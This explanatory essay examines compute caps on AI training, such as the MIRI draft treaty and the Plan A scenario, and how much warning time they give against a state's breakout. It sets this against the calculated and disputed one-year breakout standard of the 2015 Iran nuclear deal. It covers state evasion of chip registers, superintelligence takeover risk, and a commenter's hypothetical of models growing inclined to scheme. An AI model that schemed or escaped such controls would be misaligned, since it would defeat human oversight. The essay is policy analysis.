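# Warning Time from Compute Caps and What States Could Do with It

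## Compute caps, breakout and warning time

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power used to train advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It can apply to a single training run, or to the stock of AI chips that a party may hold or operate unmonitored. People who propose caps want to slow or halt AI development before it produces systems that nobody can control, and most envision an agreement between states centred on the United States and China.

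One argument advocates make for a compute cap is that a violator would still need months or years to reach dangerous capability, and other states could use that time to stop the attempt. The idea has a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal tried to keep Iran at least one year away from having enough material for a bomb.

### Why proposals limit computing power

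A modern AI model consists of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers process huge quantities of data and adjust the weights step by step until the model performs well. Pre-training is the initial stage, in which the model learns general patterns. Post-training is any later training, for instance to make the model better at writing software. Inference is running a finished model to answer questions, and most proposed caps leave inference largely unrestricted.

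The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it takes. Developers train models on specialised AI chips, which are measured against Nvidia's H100. An H100 performs about a million billion operations a second in a number format common in training. Other chips with the same combined computing power as 100 H100s count as 100 H100-equivalents.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with commentary from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the trained system can do rather than by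 the computation used, as would, presumably, a government worried about dangerous AI. But nobody can predict a system's capabilities with confidence before training, and testing it afterwards is too late if the model's mere existence is dangerous.

Computing power has the advantage that a developer can estimate it beforehand from the number of chips and the length of the run. Inspectors can also check it, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips in buildings that use conspicuous amounts of electricity, and only a few companies design or manufacture such chips.

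Computing power is only a rough proxy for capability, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve, so they pair their cap with restrictions on AI research.

### Three kinds of cap

The most familiar kind of compute cap limits a single training run. Under the MIRI draft, no party may conduct or permit a run above 10^24 FLOP, or a million billion billion operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval. The party must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and inspectors representing the United States and China must both agree in writing before training starts. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.

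Existing models have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP of post-training. By the paper's count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall published weights, but a limit on further training can at least prevent large modifications.

These limits would have constrained developers immediately. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the proposed ceiling. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling below the level at which they expect current methods to become dangerous, to leave room for better methods. They call their numbers guesses that need more study. Warning time depends on this margin. If states set a cap exactly at the danger level, a violator would reach that level as soon as it broke the cap, and nobody would get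 any warning.

Another kind of cap limits how many chips a party may hold, whatever it uses them for. In the strictest version, states would destroy most of their AI chips and the factories that make them. The MIRI draft is much less strict. It would keep existing chips in service, mainly to run existing models, and focus on preventing large training runs.

The third kind concerns chips outside monitored data centres. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a facility that the party has declared and inspectors can enter. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links, or work together on one job. The draft counts memory as well as speed, to make it harder to spread a forbidden run over many small clusters. Each party must hand over a register of the chips in such clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry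 into force. The register lists the chips' location, type and quantity, and their serial numbers where they exist. The party must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The number also fits the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, run at an efficiency they call realistic but optimistic, need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, the reporting threshold, and two years to perform 10^24, the prohibited size. Prohibited training would therefore be impractical on a small unregistered cluster. But at the same efficiency, 1,600 H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in about a week, and a data centre with 100,000 of them in under three hours.

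As of early October 2026, no state appears to have accepted any of these kinds of cap. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist.

### The claim that a cap buys time

The fullest case comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wants to delay superintelligence to 2040. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can audit. Computing power inside those data centres keeps growing, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together, so only the limit on chips outside them works as a compute cap.

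In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) explains why the group thinks cheating would be slow. He helped write Plan A but speaks only for himself. He says the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage.

In September 2026, one advocate of a pause proposed an agreement modeled directly on the Iran deal. Governments would first choose a period, then set the compute limit so that a skilled and well-funded team would need at least that long to get from what the agreement permits to what is gravely dangerous. The suggested target is two to three years, so that a year would remain if the estimate proved too generous. If progress elsewhere shortened the period, governments would lower the limit.

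Both proposals rest on the same reasoning, that a violator with few chips makes slow progress and one with many is hard to overlook. Scher and colleagues share some of this optimism. They expect that strong verification, with governments willing to enforce the rules, would be enough to stop a rogue state even while AI chips still exist.

### The doubt

Warning time under a compute cap may be short from the outset. Scher and colleagues worry that under their own draft agreement, a country that decided to flout it might build superintelligence quickly, because the chips still exist, and leave the others little chance to stop it. If states had decommissioned the chips and the supply chain, they write, the same country might need a decade or more. A commenter in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that rebuilding the supply chain and training advanced models again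 would take 10 to 20 years. Neither figure comes with a calculation, but on either estimate, a cap that leaves the hardware in place gives much less warning than decommissioning it would.

A long breakout gives warning only to states that notice it. A register lists only the chips that a party chooses to declare, and a government that wanted to hide some could sabotage its own search for them. Scher and colleagues admit that moving chips into declared sites may give too little assurance against this. They also cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the operations needed for a given result about sevenfold. Another invention of that size could shorten a violator's breakout with little outward sign.

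Governments may also see the breach and fail to act in time. In the same discussion of Plan A, a commenter invents an example. An Indian company publishes a training method that seems harmless. An American agency of 200 people is busy with other complaints, and competitors copy the method before the agency's talks with the Indian regulator make progress. A month later there are hints that models trained this way have become more inclined to scheme. Another month passes before the agency reaches the President, who is occupied with a war and an environmental conference. The example concerns a gradual weakening of research rules, which is easier to ignore than the expulsion of inspectors. The commenter trusts governments rather more with chips and factories, because these are physical objects.

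Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes a more institutional objection. In Plan A, a president quickly compels the laboratories and binds the country for a decade. But private firms own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and money, courts rule on property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Semafor compared the plan's picture of world leaders setting politics and greed aside to a fairy tale. Friedman's objection is mainly about making an agreement, but several of the same bodies would have a say in any forceful response to a breach.

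### The accounting

To settle any of this one has to put the pieces on a single timeline. A breakout is a party's attempt to reach the forbidden capability in breach of the agreement, and breakout time runs from the start of the attempt until the party has that capability. Detection delay runs from the same start until another state holds the first credible sign. What remains is the warning time:

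warning time = breakout time − detection delay

Two things have to fit inside it. Decision time runs from the first credible sign to the order to act, and so includes the work of confirming the evidence and persuading allies. Effect time runs from the order until the response stops, slows or offsets the breakout. A response is in time only if

decision time + effect time ≤ warning time

In an invented case, a country begins a breakout that will take 12 months. Another state's intelligence service picks up a credible sign after 5 months, so the warning time is 7 months. Governments debate for 3 months before they give an order, which leaves 4 months for the response to take effect. Sanctions that need 6 months to hurt would be 2 months too late. A measure that disabled the chips within weeks would take effect in time, even if the debate had lasted somewhat longer.

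The example shows why a breakout time such as "one year" is not enough to tell how long other states would have to act. They had only 4 usable months out of 12, even though nobody was especially slow. If detection had taken 9 months, the 3 months of debate would have used up all the warning time. If detection takes longer than the breakout, warning time is negative, and other states learn of the project only after it has produced results.

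A response that only slows the violator can still help if other governments use the extra time to stop the project. In the example, if a cut in chip supplies adds half a year to the remaining work, those governments have half a year more to stop it.

Breakout time runs until someone has a dangerous system, which is different from crossing a legal threshold. A run of just over 10^24 FLOP would breach the MIRI draft, but the draft says such a run would probably not produce anything dangerous with 2025 methods. Nobody knows exactly where dangerous capability begins, so estimates of breakout time have a weaker starting point than in the nuclear case, where analysts can work from centrifuge output.

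### Open and covert breakout

In an open breakout, the violator expels the inspectors or renounces the limits. Other states know at once, so detection delay is close to zero and nearly all of the breakout time becomes warning time. In the invented case, a 12-month breakout would leave 9 months for the response after the 3 months of debate. But an open breakout would probably take less than 12 months, because a violator that no longer hides can use every chip on its territory, including those in the declared data centres.

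In a covert breakout, the violator hides the project from inspectors and intelligence services and can use only the chips it can conceal. The work goes more slowly than in an open breakout, but the delay in detection may use up much of the extra time. The decade in Alexander's account is an estimate for this case, where the violator has only the hidden 1.5% of chips. It does not apply to a government that seizes the other 98.5% on its own soil.

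The kinds of cap therefore serve different purposes. A limit on unmonitored chips lengthens a covert breakout, since a state has fewer chips it can use in secret. Limiting total holdings lengthens an open breakout by reducing the number of chips a state could seize. The limit on training runs defines what counts as a violation, and the MIRI draft also requires parties to assume that unauthorised AI development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, so they don't have to argue about intent. Putting chips into a few known sites also helps against open breakout, because other states can more easily disable them there.

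A government could combine secret and open breakout. It could develop its methods on a small hidden cluster, then expel the inspectors only when it was ready to start the final training run in its large data centres. If nobody had noticed the secret phase, the warning time would be no longer than that run.

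## How the Iran deal's one-year standard was calculated and disputed

On 14 July 2015 Iran concluded a nuclear agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. American negotiators could estimate fairly well whether those limits gave the year of breakout time they wanted, because the work needed to enrich uranium can be calculated and inspectors had watched Iran's centrifuges for years. Experts' estimates still differed by a factor of four, and some experts doubted that a year would be enough even if the negotiators' estimate was right.

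### What the year measured

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that fuels a nuclear explosion. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium in the form of a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Power station fuel usually contains 3 to 5% uranium-235 and weapons-grade uranium at least 90%. The same equipment can make both, as a former US nuclear security official explained in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*

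The one year was the time Iran would need, from the start of a dash for a bomb, to produce one "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, defines that quantity as 25 kg of uranium-235. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* stresses that the uranium would still be a gas at that point. The year does not include the time Iran would then need to convert the gas to metal, build an explosive device around it and fit the device to a missile.

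Before an interim agreement in 2013, Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, was two to three months by most accounts. According to one writer's recollection in Defense One, US negotiators had instructions to push it to one year and hold it there for a decade or more. In *Inflection Point*, Kahl wanted to stop Iran from being able to produce bomb material too quickly or too secretly for other states to detect it and respond, which resembles the argument for warning time under a compute cap. The US government considered a year enough time to detect and respond, according to the Washington Institute (2015), a think tank on Middle East policy.

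The twelve-month standard looks more like a judgment than a calculation. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* notes that the interim agreement aimed for a breakout time of only two to three months, which the United States was evidently willing to accept for a while.

E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) set the limits on which the one-year breakout time depended. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, the IR-1. For 15 years, it could enrich to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level. Iran had previously had about 19,000 centrifuges and 12,000 kg of enriched uranium, some of it at nearly 20%. Negotiators could trade these limits against each other, since a larger stock with fewer centrifuges,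 for example, could give the same breakout time.

### The separative work calculation

Analysts measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Enrichment splits a mass of uranium F, the feed, into a product P with more uranium-235 and a waste W with less. If f, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in feed, product and waste, the work is

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

where

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

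No uranium disappears in the process, so F = P × (p − w) / (f − w), and W = F − P.

A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, which is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235. If the waste contains 0.3%, Iran would need 6,062 kg of natural uranium as feed and would discard 6,035 kg. The value function V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so the enrichment requires about 5,360 separative work units (SWU). At 0.9 SWU per machine per year, 5,060 centrifuges supply about 4,550 SWU a year and would take about 14 months. Training time under a compute cap is calculated the same way, by dividing the total number of operations by the speed of the available chips.

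But Iran could have started from its stock of enriched uranium instead of natural uranium. The 300 kg limit refers to uranium hexafluoride, about two thirds of which is uranium by weight, so Iran could keep about 203 kg of uranium at 3.67%. Producing that from natural uranium takes about 940 SWU. A dash that used the stock would therefore need only about 4,420 SWU, which takes 11.6 months, almost exactly the official year.

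The one-year estimate depended heavily on the 300 kg cap on Iran's stock of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to 3.67%, because enriching natural uranium to that level takes nearly two thirds of the effort of reaching 90%. With about 1,100 kg of the gas, the same centrifuges could have produced enough 90% enriched uranium for one bomb in about five months.

The other inputs are less firm. *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015), by Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA deputy director general for safeguards, put the work for a significant quantity at about 5,000 SWU. This lower figure is reasonable if Iran leaves more uranium-235 in the waste. If the waste contains 0.4% uranium-235, the work falls to about 4,700 SWU and the time from natural uranium to 12.5 months, though the dash then uses about 8,000 kg of feed. Some commentators in the dispute also define a significant quantity as 25 kg of 90% enriched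 uranium rather than 25 kg of uranium-235, which shortens the 11.6 months to about ten.

Heinonen gave the past output of an IR-1 as 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* calculates that about 126,500 IR-1s would be needed to produce 100,000 SWU a year, or about 0.8 SWU per machine. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Analysis* estimates that 5,060 machines would make 1,400 to 2,000 kg of 3.5% uranium hexafluoride a year, which implies 0.8 to 1.2 SWU per machine. So 0.9 SWU a year is a fair middle value.

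The stored centrifuges are harder to account for. The deal took about 13,000 centrifuges out of service, including 1,000 of the faster IR-2m type, but left them in Iran under IAEA monitoring. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) objected that the American estimate assumed Iran would expel the inspectors and then install no more centrifuges for a year. The arithmetic supports this objection, since the calculation reaches one year without counting any reinstalled centrifuges.

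The table shows what reinstallation could do if Iran brings back 500 IR-1s a month from the first day, matching its fastest past yearly pace, and if all 1,000 IR-2ms start work after three months and add 4,500 SWU a year, nearly doubling capacity.

| Assumptions | Breakout time in months |
|---|---|
| Natural uranium only, 0.9 SWU per machine | 14.1 |
| With the 300 kg stock, 0.75 SWU per machine | 14.0 |
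| With the 300 kg stock, 0.9 SWU per machine | 11.6 |
| With the 300 kg stock, 1 SWU per machine | 10.5 |
| As in the 11.6-month case, with IR-1s returning at 500 a month | 8.3 |
| As in the 11.6-month case, with 1,000 IR-2ms after three months | 7.3 |
| As in the 11.6-month case, with both | 6.3 |

All these figures assume that nothing breaks. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* calls perfect performance unlikely, and hastily installed machines fail more often.

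The one-year breakout time was also temporary. President Obama said that in years 13 to 15, with better centrifuges in service, breakout time would shrink almost to zero. The Bipartisan Policy Center estimated that if Iran complied fully, breakout time would be about ten weeks from year 13 and less than three weeks in year 16. The estimate relied partly on Iran's claim that a newer centrifuge, the IR-8, was 17 times as fast as the IR-1. There was no operating data to support that claim.

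### Kuperman's three months

Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, disputed Obama's one-year estimate in the New York Times on 23 June 2015, three weeks before the negotiators finished. He put breakout time under the expected deal at about three months. He argued that the estimate relied on overly optimistic assumptions that Iran would use only the 5,060 permitted centrifuges, start mainly from unenriched uranium, and need a full significant quantity for a bomb.

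Graham Allison and Gary Samore replied on 2 July in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*. They pointed out that Iran would have to take the spare centrifuges out of a sealed store, reassemble them and repair the damaged ones. This would take weeks or even months, and inspectors would notice immediately. They also disputed Kuperman's expectation that Iran would keep large amounts of uranium in solid form and turn it back into gas within weeks, saying Iran would have to dilute such material or ship it abroad. An expert might build a bomb with less than a significant quantity, but most specialists expected a first bomb to need more.

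Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, whose author had helped to write an official US factsheet on the 2013 agreement, replied that Iran would need more than two years to install 13,000 centrifuges, even at its recent pace. Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 between November 2011 and November 2012, and another 6,000 in the following year.

The Brookings author also opposed destroying the spare centrifuges, arguing that Iran would then have demanded the right to manufacture replacements for worn-out machines, and that a legitimate centrifuge industry would have made a secret one harder to spot. A compute cap presents a similar choice between storing surplus AI chips under seal and destroying them.

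Kuperman answered on 6 July in the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*. He wrote that he had never claimed the spare machines would work instantly, and that detection by inspectors was irrelevant because he was describing an open breakout. He calculated that a bomb with 13 kg of weapons-grade uranium, instead of 27 kg, would halve the breakout time from twelve months to six. Converting a sixth of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20% back to gas would then cut it to four months, and reinstalling the IR-2ms would cut it to three.

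Both sides were partly right about the centrifuges. The one-year figure ignored machines that Iran could have reinstalled, and in an open breakout the alarm would not have stopped the work. But reinstallation alone would have cut the time to between six and eight months, at least twice Kuperman's figure.

His argument about nearly 20% uranium became much weaker when the final text appeared. Annex I of the deal, which the Security Council attached to *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, required Iran to turn this material into reactor fuel plates, sell it abroad or dilute it. Iran also agreed that for 15 years it would not build or operate a plant to convert plates back into gas. Allison and Samore were not quite right either, since the plates could stay in the country, but a violator would have needed a conversion plant before it could use them.

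The remaining dispute, over the amount of uranium per bomb, matters more than everything else in the exchange. Kuperman took the 13 kg from a study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, which gave it as the amount a bomb-maker with low technical capability would need for a yield near that of the Hiroshima bomb. With 13 kg of 90% uranium, the formula gives about 2,500 SWU. The permitted stock supplies 940 of these, whatever the bomb's size. The rest takes about four months, even with no reinstalled machines and no 20% uranium. If Kuperman was right about the 13 kg, the time needed was even shorter than the half-year he estimated.

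Kuperman was right that a significant quantity is a convention, not a physical minimum. The Brookings author called this his most salient argument, but expected Iran, having risked so much, to want certainty that its first weapon would work. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) adds that manufacturing wastes material, so an inexperienced state would probably need the full quantity or more. A full quantity seems the better guess for a first attempt, but other governments could not have been sure of it. Kuperman imagined Iran expelling the inspectors and announcing three months later that it had a bomb and would use it against anyone who attacked. Even if Iran was bluffing, nobody could have ruled out that it had a bomb.

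Heinonen's shorter estimates had a different basis. In March 2015, before the framework agreement of 2 April set the number of centrifuges at 5,060, he calculated seven to eight months for 6,500 centrifuges with some uranium enriched to 3.5% as feed. His own figures of 5,000 SWU for a bomb and 1 SWU per machine give about the same result with a stock of around 300 kg. For 5,060 machines, the same assumptions give nine to ten months, which is closer to the official estimate.

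In June 2015, Heinonen and Henderson warned in *How to Make Sure Iran's One Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does not Shrink* that nobody knew the exact output of the IR-1 centrifuge, and that Iran might be able to enrich more than Washington thought. The warning was fair, but each centrifuge would have needed to produce about 1.75 separative work units (SWU) a year to cut the breakout time to six months, and the best past output was about 1 SWU a year.

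### Whether a year would have been enough

Other critics accepted the one-year figure and asked what governments would do with the time. In *The Iran Time Bomb*, a Washington Post article, Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh described the stages of a response. Michael Hayden had directed the CIA, and Ray Takeyh was at the Council on Foreign Relations. After the first sign of cheating, several intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and the national laboratories would all want to examine the data, and it could be months before the director of national intelligence took a case to the president. The IAEA would then have to negotiate with Iran for access, which might take months more. The United States would then need at least a few more months to persuade the other powers, including Russia and China, which could veto action in the Security Council. New sanctions would start to press on Iran's economy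 only after that.

Hayden and colleagues acknowledged that the United States could use force without waiting for any of this. But it had never done so in response to an arms control violation, and they expected Iran to cheat in small steps, none serious enough to provoke a crisis.

The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* predicted that governments would argue over what the evidence meant, and that negotiators who had spent years on an agreement would be reluctant to find that it had failed. Such an argument had already occurred under the interim agreement, when an independent research institute reported evidence that Iran had fed gas into an advanced centrifuge, the IR-5. The United States told Iran to stop, but Iran denied any violation and said it would keep testing when it saw fit.

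Secretary of State John Kerry maintained that a year gave the world plenty of time to react. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) argued that it made little practical difference whether a breakout took six, 12 or 24 months, because inspectors would quickly detect anything as brazen as producing bomb material at monitored sites, and the United States, with large forces in the Persian Gulf, could launch air strikes within days.

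These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the writers have different cases in mind. If a government expels inspectors and starts enriching to 90%, the breach is clear, and a few months may be enough if others are willing to bomb its plants. When the breach is ambiguous and governments want to respond with sanctions, the months of delay that Hayden and colleagues describe accumulate quickly. A year's warning was therefore most useful if Iran raced openly for a bomb, which was the least likely way for it to cheat.

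### Access and snapback on the calendar

Hayden and colleagues wrote before the deal was final, and negotiators shortened some of the stages that worried them. At Natanz, the one site where Iran could enrich, inspectors could enter daily on request. For suspicious sites that Iran had not declared, the deal limited disputes over access to 24 days. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days from the IAEA's request to agree on a solution. After that, the Joint Commission, made up of Iran, the six powers and the EU, had seven days to advise. Five of its eight votes were enough, so the United States and the Europeans could outvote Iran, Russia and China together. Iran then had three days to comply.

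If Iran still refused, any of the other parties could start the dispute process, which ended at the Security Council. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the lifting of sanctions. If it did not adopt one, the earlier UN sanctions returned automatically at the end of the 30th day. A veto therefore could not protect Iran, since it would block the resolution that kept the sanctions lifted. This procedure, known as snapback, was used against Iran in 2025.

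| Step | Longest time in days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Iran and the IAEA try to agree on access | 14 | 14 |
| Joint Commission advises | 7 | 21 |
| Iran complies or refuses | 3 | 24 |
| Joint Commission considers the dispute | 15 | 39 |
| Foreign ministers, an advisory board or both consider it | 15 | 54 |
| Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 | 59 |
| Security Council votes, or sanctions return | 30 | 89 |

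The sequence takes 89 days, about three months, unless the parties agree to extend the stages that come before the matter reaches the Security Council. In an open breakout, the powers would not need to negotiate access, and the remaining steps would take 65 days. The Bipartisan Policy Center counted only 30 days, so it treated four weeks as the shortest breakout that the powers could still confront. If the request for access came on the first day of an 11.6-month breakout, sanctions would return with nearly nine months left. On Kuperman's estimate of the breakout time, they would return just as Iran finished.

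But the 24 days run only from the formal request. Before that, the IAEA had to explain its concerns to Iran and ask for clarification, and the deal set no deadline for Iran's answer. As INSS, an Israeli research institute, emphasised, a government with secret intelligence could not demand an inspection itself and had to convince the IAEA first. No treaty could limit the months that American agencies might spend checking their own evidence. The deal thus removed much of the delay that Hayden and colleagues expected from Iran and the Security Council, but little of what they expected in Washington.

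Using snapback also risked turning a limited breach into an open breakout, because Iran had stated that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments.

### The trouble with relying on one number

Supporters and opponents alike judged the deal largely by its twelve-month breakout time, which Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, considered misleading. Analysts using the same data calculated different breakout times because they disagreed about how efficient the centrifuges were and how long Iran would need to rearrange them. After Iran had the uranium, building a weapon would take another six to 18 months. A state with one untested bomb also has a poor deterrent, and Crisis Group estimated that producing enough uranium for a second bomb, to use in a test, would double the breakout time. The formula gives about 26 months, slightly more than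 double, because the stock of enriched uranium that the deal permitted would reduce the work only for the first bomb.

The extra months it takes to build a weapon are less useful to other states than they might seem. The Arms Control Association points out that building a weapon is easier to hide than enrichment, and that its progress is harder to measure.

Both organisations thought a secret plant was a greater danger than a breakout at the monitored sites, and US intelligence agencies also considered it the more likely route. Iran had built both of its enrichment plants, at Natanz and Fordow, in secret. The one-year figure did not apply to a secret plant, because it was calculated from centrifuges whose number and location inspectors knew. Crisis Group feared that the debate about breakout time was distracting from monitoring.

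Breakout time also measures a state's capability rather than its intent. In the four years before the deal, Iran could have produced the material for a bomb in under six months, but it did not try. The Arms Control Association made the same point in 2020. Iran was then exceeding the deal's limits after the American withdrawal, and its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months, but there was no sign that it had decided to build a weapon. The association worried that governments might treat the end of breakout time as their last chance to act and use this to justify a military strike. A strike would set the programme back, but it might also persuade Iran that it needed the bomb.

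## What happened to Iran's warning time after 2018

Iran's breakout time stayed at about one year for roughly three and a half years after the deal's limits took effect in January 2016. In January 2019, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, still put it at about 12 months. In May 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

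After the United States left the agreement, Iran dropped the limits one after another over several years, mostly in public. It never made the open dash for a bomb that the negotiators had planned for.

### From a year to a few months

President Trump announced the American withdrawal on 8 May 2018 and brought back US sanctions, although Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran kept to them for another year, then declared on 8 May 2019 that it would start to exceed some of them. According to *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019), by the American security think tank JINSA, further breaches were to follow on 7 July and every 60 days after that, unless the remaining parties made up for the American sanctions.

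Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium passed the 300 kg limit on 1 July 2019, and a week later Iran raised enrichment from 3.67% to 4.5%. In September it installed more advanced centrifuges at Natanz, and in November it began enriching at Fordow, which is inside a mountain. On 5 January 2020 it announced that it would no longer observe any limit on enrichment. The United States Institute of Peace's *Timeline* puts the stock at 1,572 kg of uranium in June 2020, nearly eight times what the deal allowed. Estimates of breakout time then ranged from three to six months.

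Iran told the IAEA about its breaches in advance, and the agency monitored and reported them, so the detection delay was zero or less.

The other parties had a fairly quick remedy called snapback, which could restore UN sanctions in about 65 days under the deal's timetable. Britain, France and Germany did not use it for six years. The Arms Control Association argued in 2020 that Iran's steps were reversible and aimed at sanctions relief, so there was still time to influence its decisions. For a government that took this view, snapback would have destroyed the agreement it wanted to save. The United States relied on its own sanctions, which Iran was protesting.

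### From months to days

The pace increased after November 2020, when assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading figure in Iran's nuclear programme. In December Iran's parliament passed a law that curtailed inspections and required the country to produce uranium enriched to 20%. Iran began enriching to 20% at Fordow on 4 January 2021, and to 60% in mid-April.

Enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine tenths of the effort needed to reach 90%, and at 60% very little work remains. By the separative work formula, turning 49 kg of 60% uranium into a significant quantity at 90% takes about 62 SWU if the waste still contains 20% uranium-235. Starting from natural uranium takes 5,360 SWU. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges that the deal permitted could have done the remaining work from 60% in five days, not counting the time needed to rearrange them.

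The published estimates stop falling steadily from 2022, because by then analysts were disagreeing over a matter of days. In March 2022, a State Department official put the time at as little as one week. Albright and Burkhard (2022) put it at zero in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, because they believed Iran already had enough 60% enriched uranium to make an explosive. Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's top policy official, told Congress in February 2023 that Iran would need about 12 days, according to Good Morning America.

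| Date | State of the programme | Breakout estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Iran within the limits | about 12 months | Arms Control Association |
| June 2020 | Enrichment to 4.5%, stock nearly 8 times the limit | 3 to 6 months | Arms Control Association |
| September 2020 | Stock about 10 times the limit | 3 to 4 months | USIP |
| September 2021 | Enrichment to 60% since April | 1 to 2 months | USIP |
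| March 2022 | Stock of 60% uranium growing | as little as 1 week | Congressional Research Service |
| June 2022 | Enough 60% uranium for one explosive | zero | Albright and Burkhard |
| February 2023 | 87.5 kg of 60% uranium | about 12 days | Good Morning America |
| March 2023 | Little changed | 10 to 15 days | USIP |
| May 2025 | Enough enriched uranium for several bombs | probably under 1 week | Congressional Research Service |

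By early 2024, Iran's total stock of enriched uranium had reached 5.5 tonnes, about 27 times the 2015 nuclear deal's limit, according to NDTV. Iran spent more than three years within days or weeks of having enough material for a bomb. US intelligence agencies still judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon.

### Why talks could not bring the year back

In February 2022 American diplomats said that negotiations to restore the deal were in their final stages. By then the Biden administration reportedly expected that even a successful outcome would leave breakout time well short of a year. State Department officials acknowledged that it would be less than a year. *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (Misztal and Ruhe, 2022) put it at 4.8 to 6.5 months, depending on which centrifuges Iran had.

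Iran could ship out its uranium and dismantle its centrifuges, but its engineers would keep what they had learned. *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, from the think tank CSIS, identifies producing uranium enriched to 60% and using advanced centrifuges more widely as the experience most likely to make a one-year warning time impossible.

*Coming Up Short*, a 2026 blog post by Strategic Simplicity, uses a simplified model to estimate the size of the effect. The model assumes that in 2015 Iran could have added two groups of about 170 old centrifuges a month. Ten years later it was installing about six groups a month, and each of the newer machines does roughly 6 SWU a year. Each month's installation would add about 6,000 SWU a year, more than the whole permitted fleet of 2015 could supply. Breakout would now take four to five months under the 2015 limits, and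 perhaps six or seven if Iran started with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium.

The author calls the calculation crude. It assumes that Iran has the machines in storage or can make them that quickly, which may no longer be true after two rounds of bombing. But it points in the same direction as the official estimates, and it means that even a stricter deal than the 2015 one might not restore the year of warning.

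The talks failed in any case. In August 2022 Iran's president, Ebrahim Raisi, said Iran would agree to a deal only if the IAEA closed its investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. According to The Express Tribune, Kahl said six months later that the deal was "on ice".

### What inspectors could still see

Inspectors were losing access during the same years. In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring required by the deal, leaving only the ordinary inspections under its basic agreement with the IAEA. That June an explosion damaged a workshop for centrifuge parts at Karaj. Iran blamed Israel and would not let the IAEA repair its cameras there. In October the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the monitoring programme was "no longer intact".

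Diplomatic pressure tended to make matters worse. In June 2022 the IAEA's board of governors voted 30 to 2 to criticise Iran over the uranium traces, with Russia and China opposed. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras. After another resolution that November, it began enriching to 60% at Fordow as well.

Inspectors could still enter the enrichment plants. In January 2023 they found that Iran had changed the connections between centrifuges at Fordow without telling them, and also found particles of uranium enriched to 83.7%. So they had a good chance of noticing a dash for weapons-grade uranium at a known site. But they could no longer count the centrifuges Iran was making, so they could not judge whether it could equip a secret plant.

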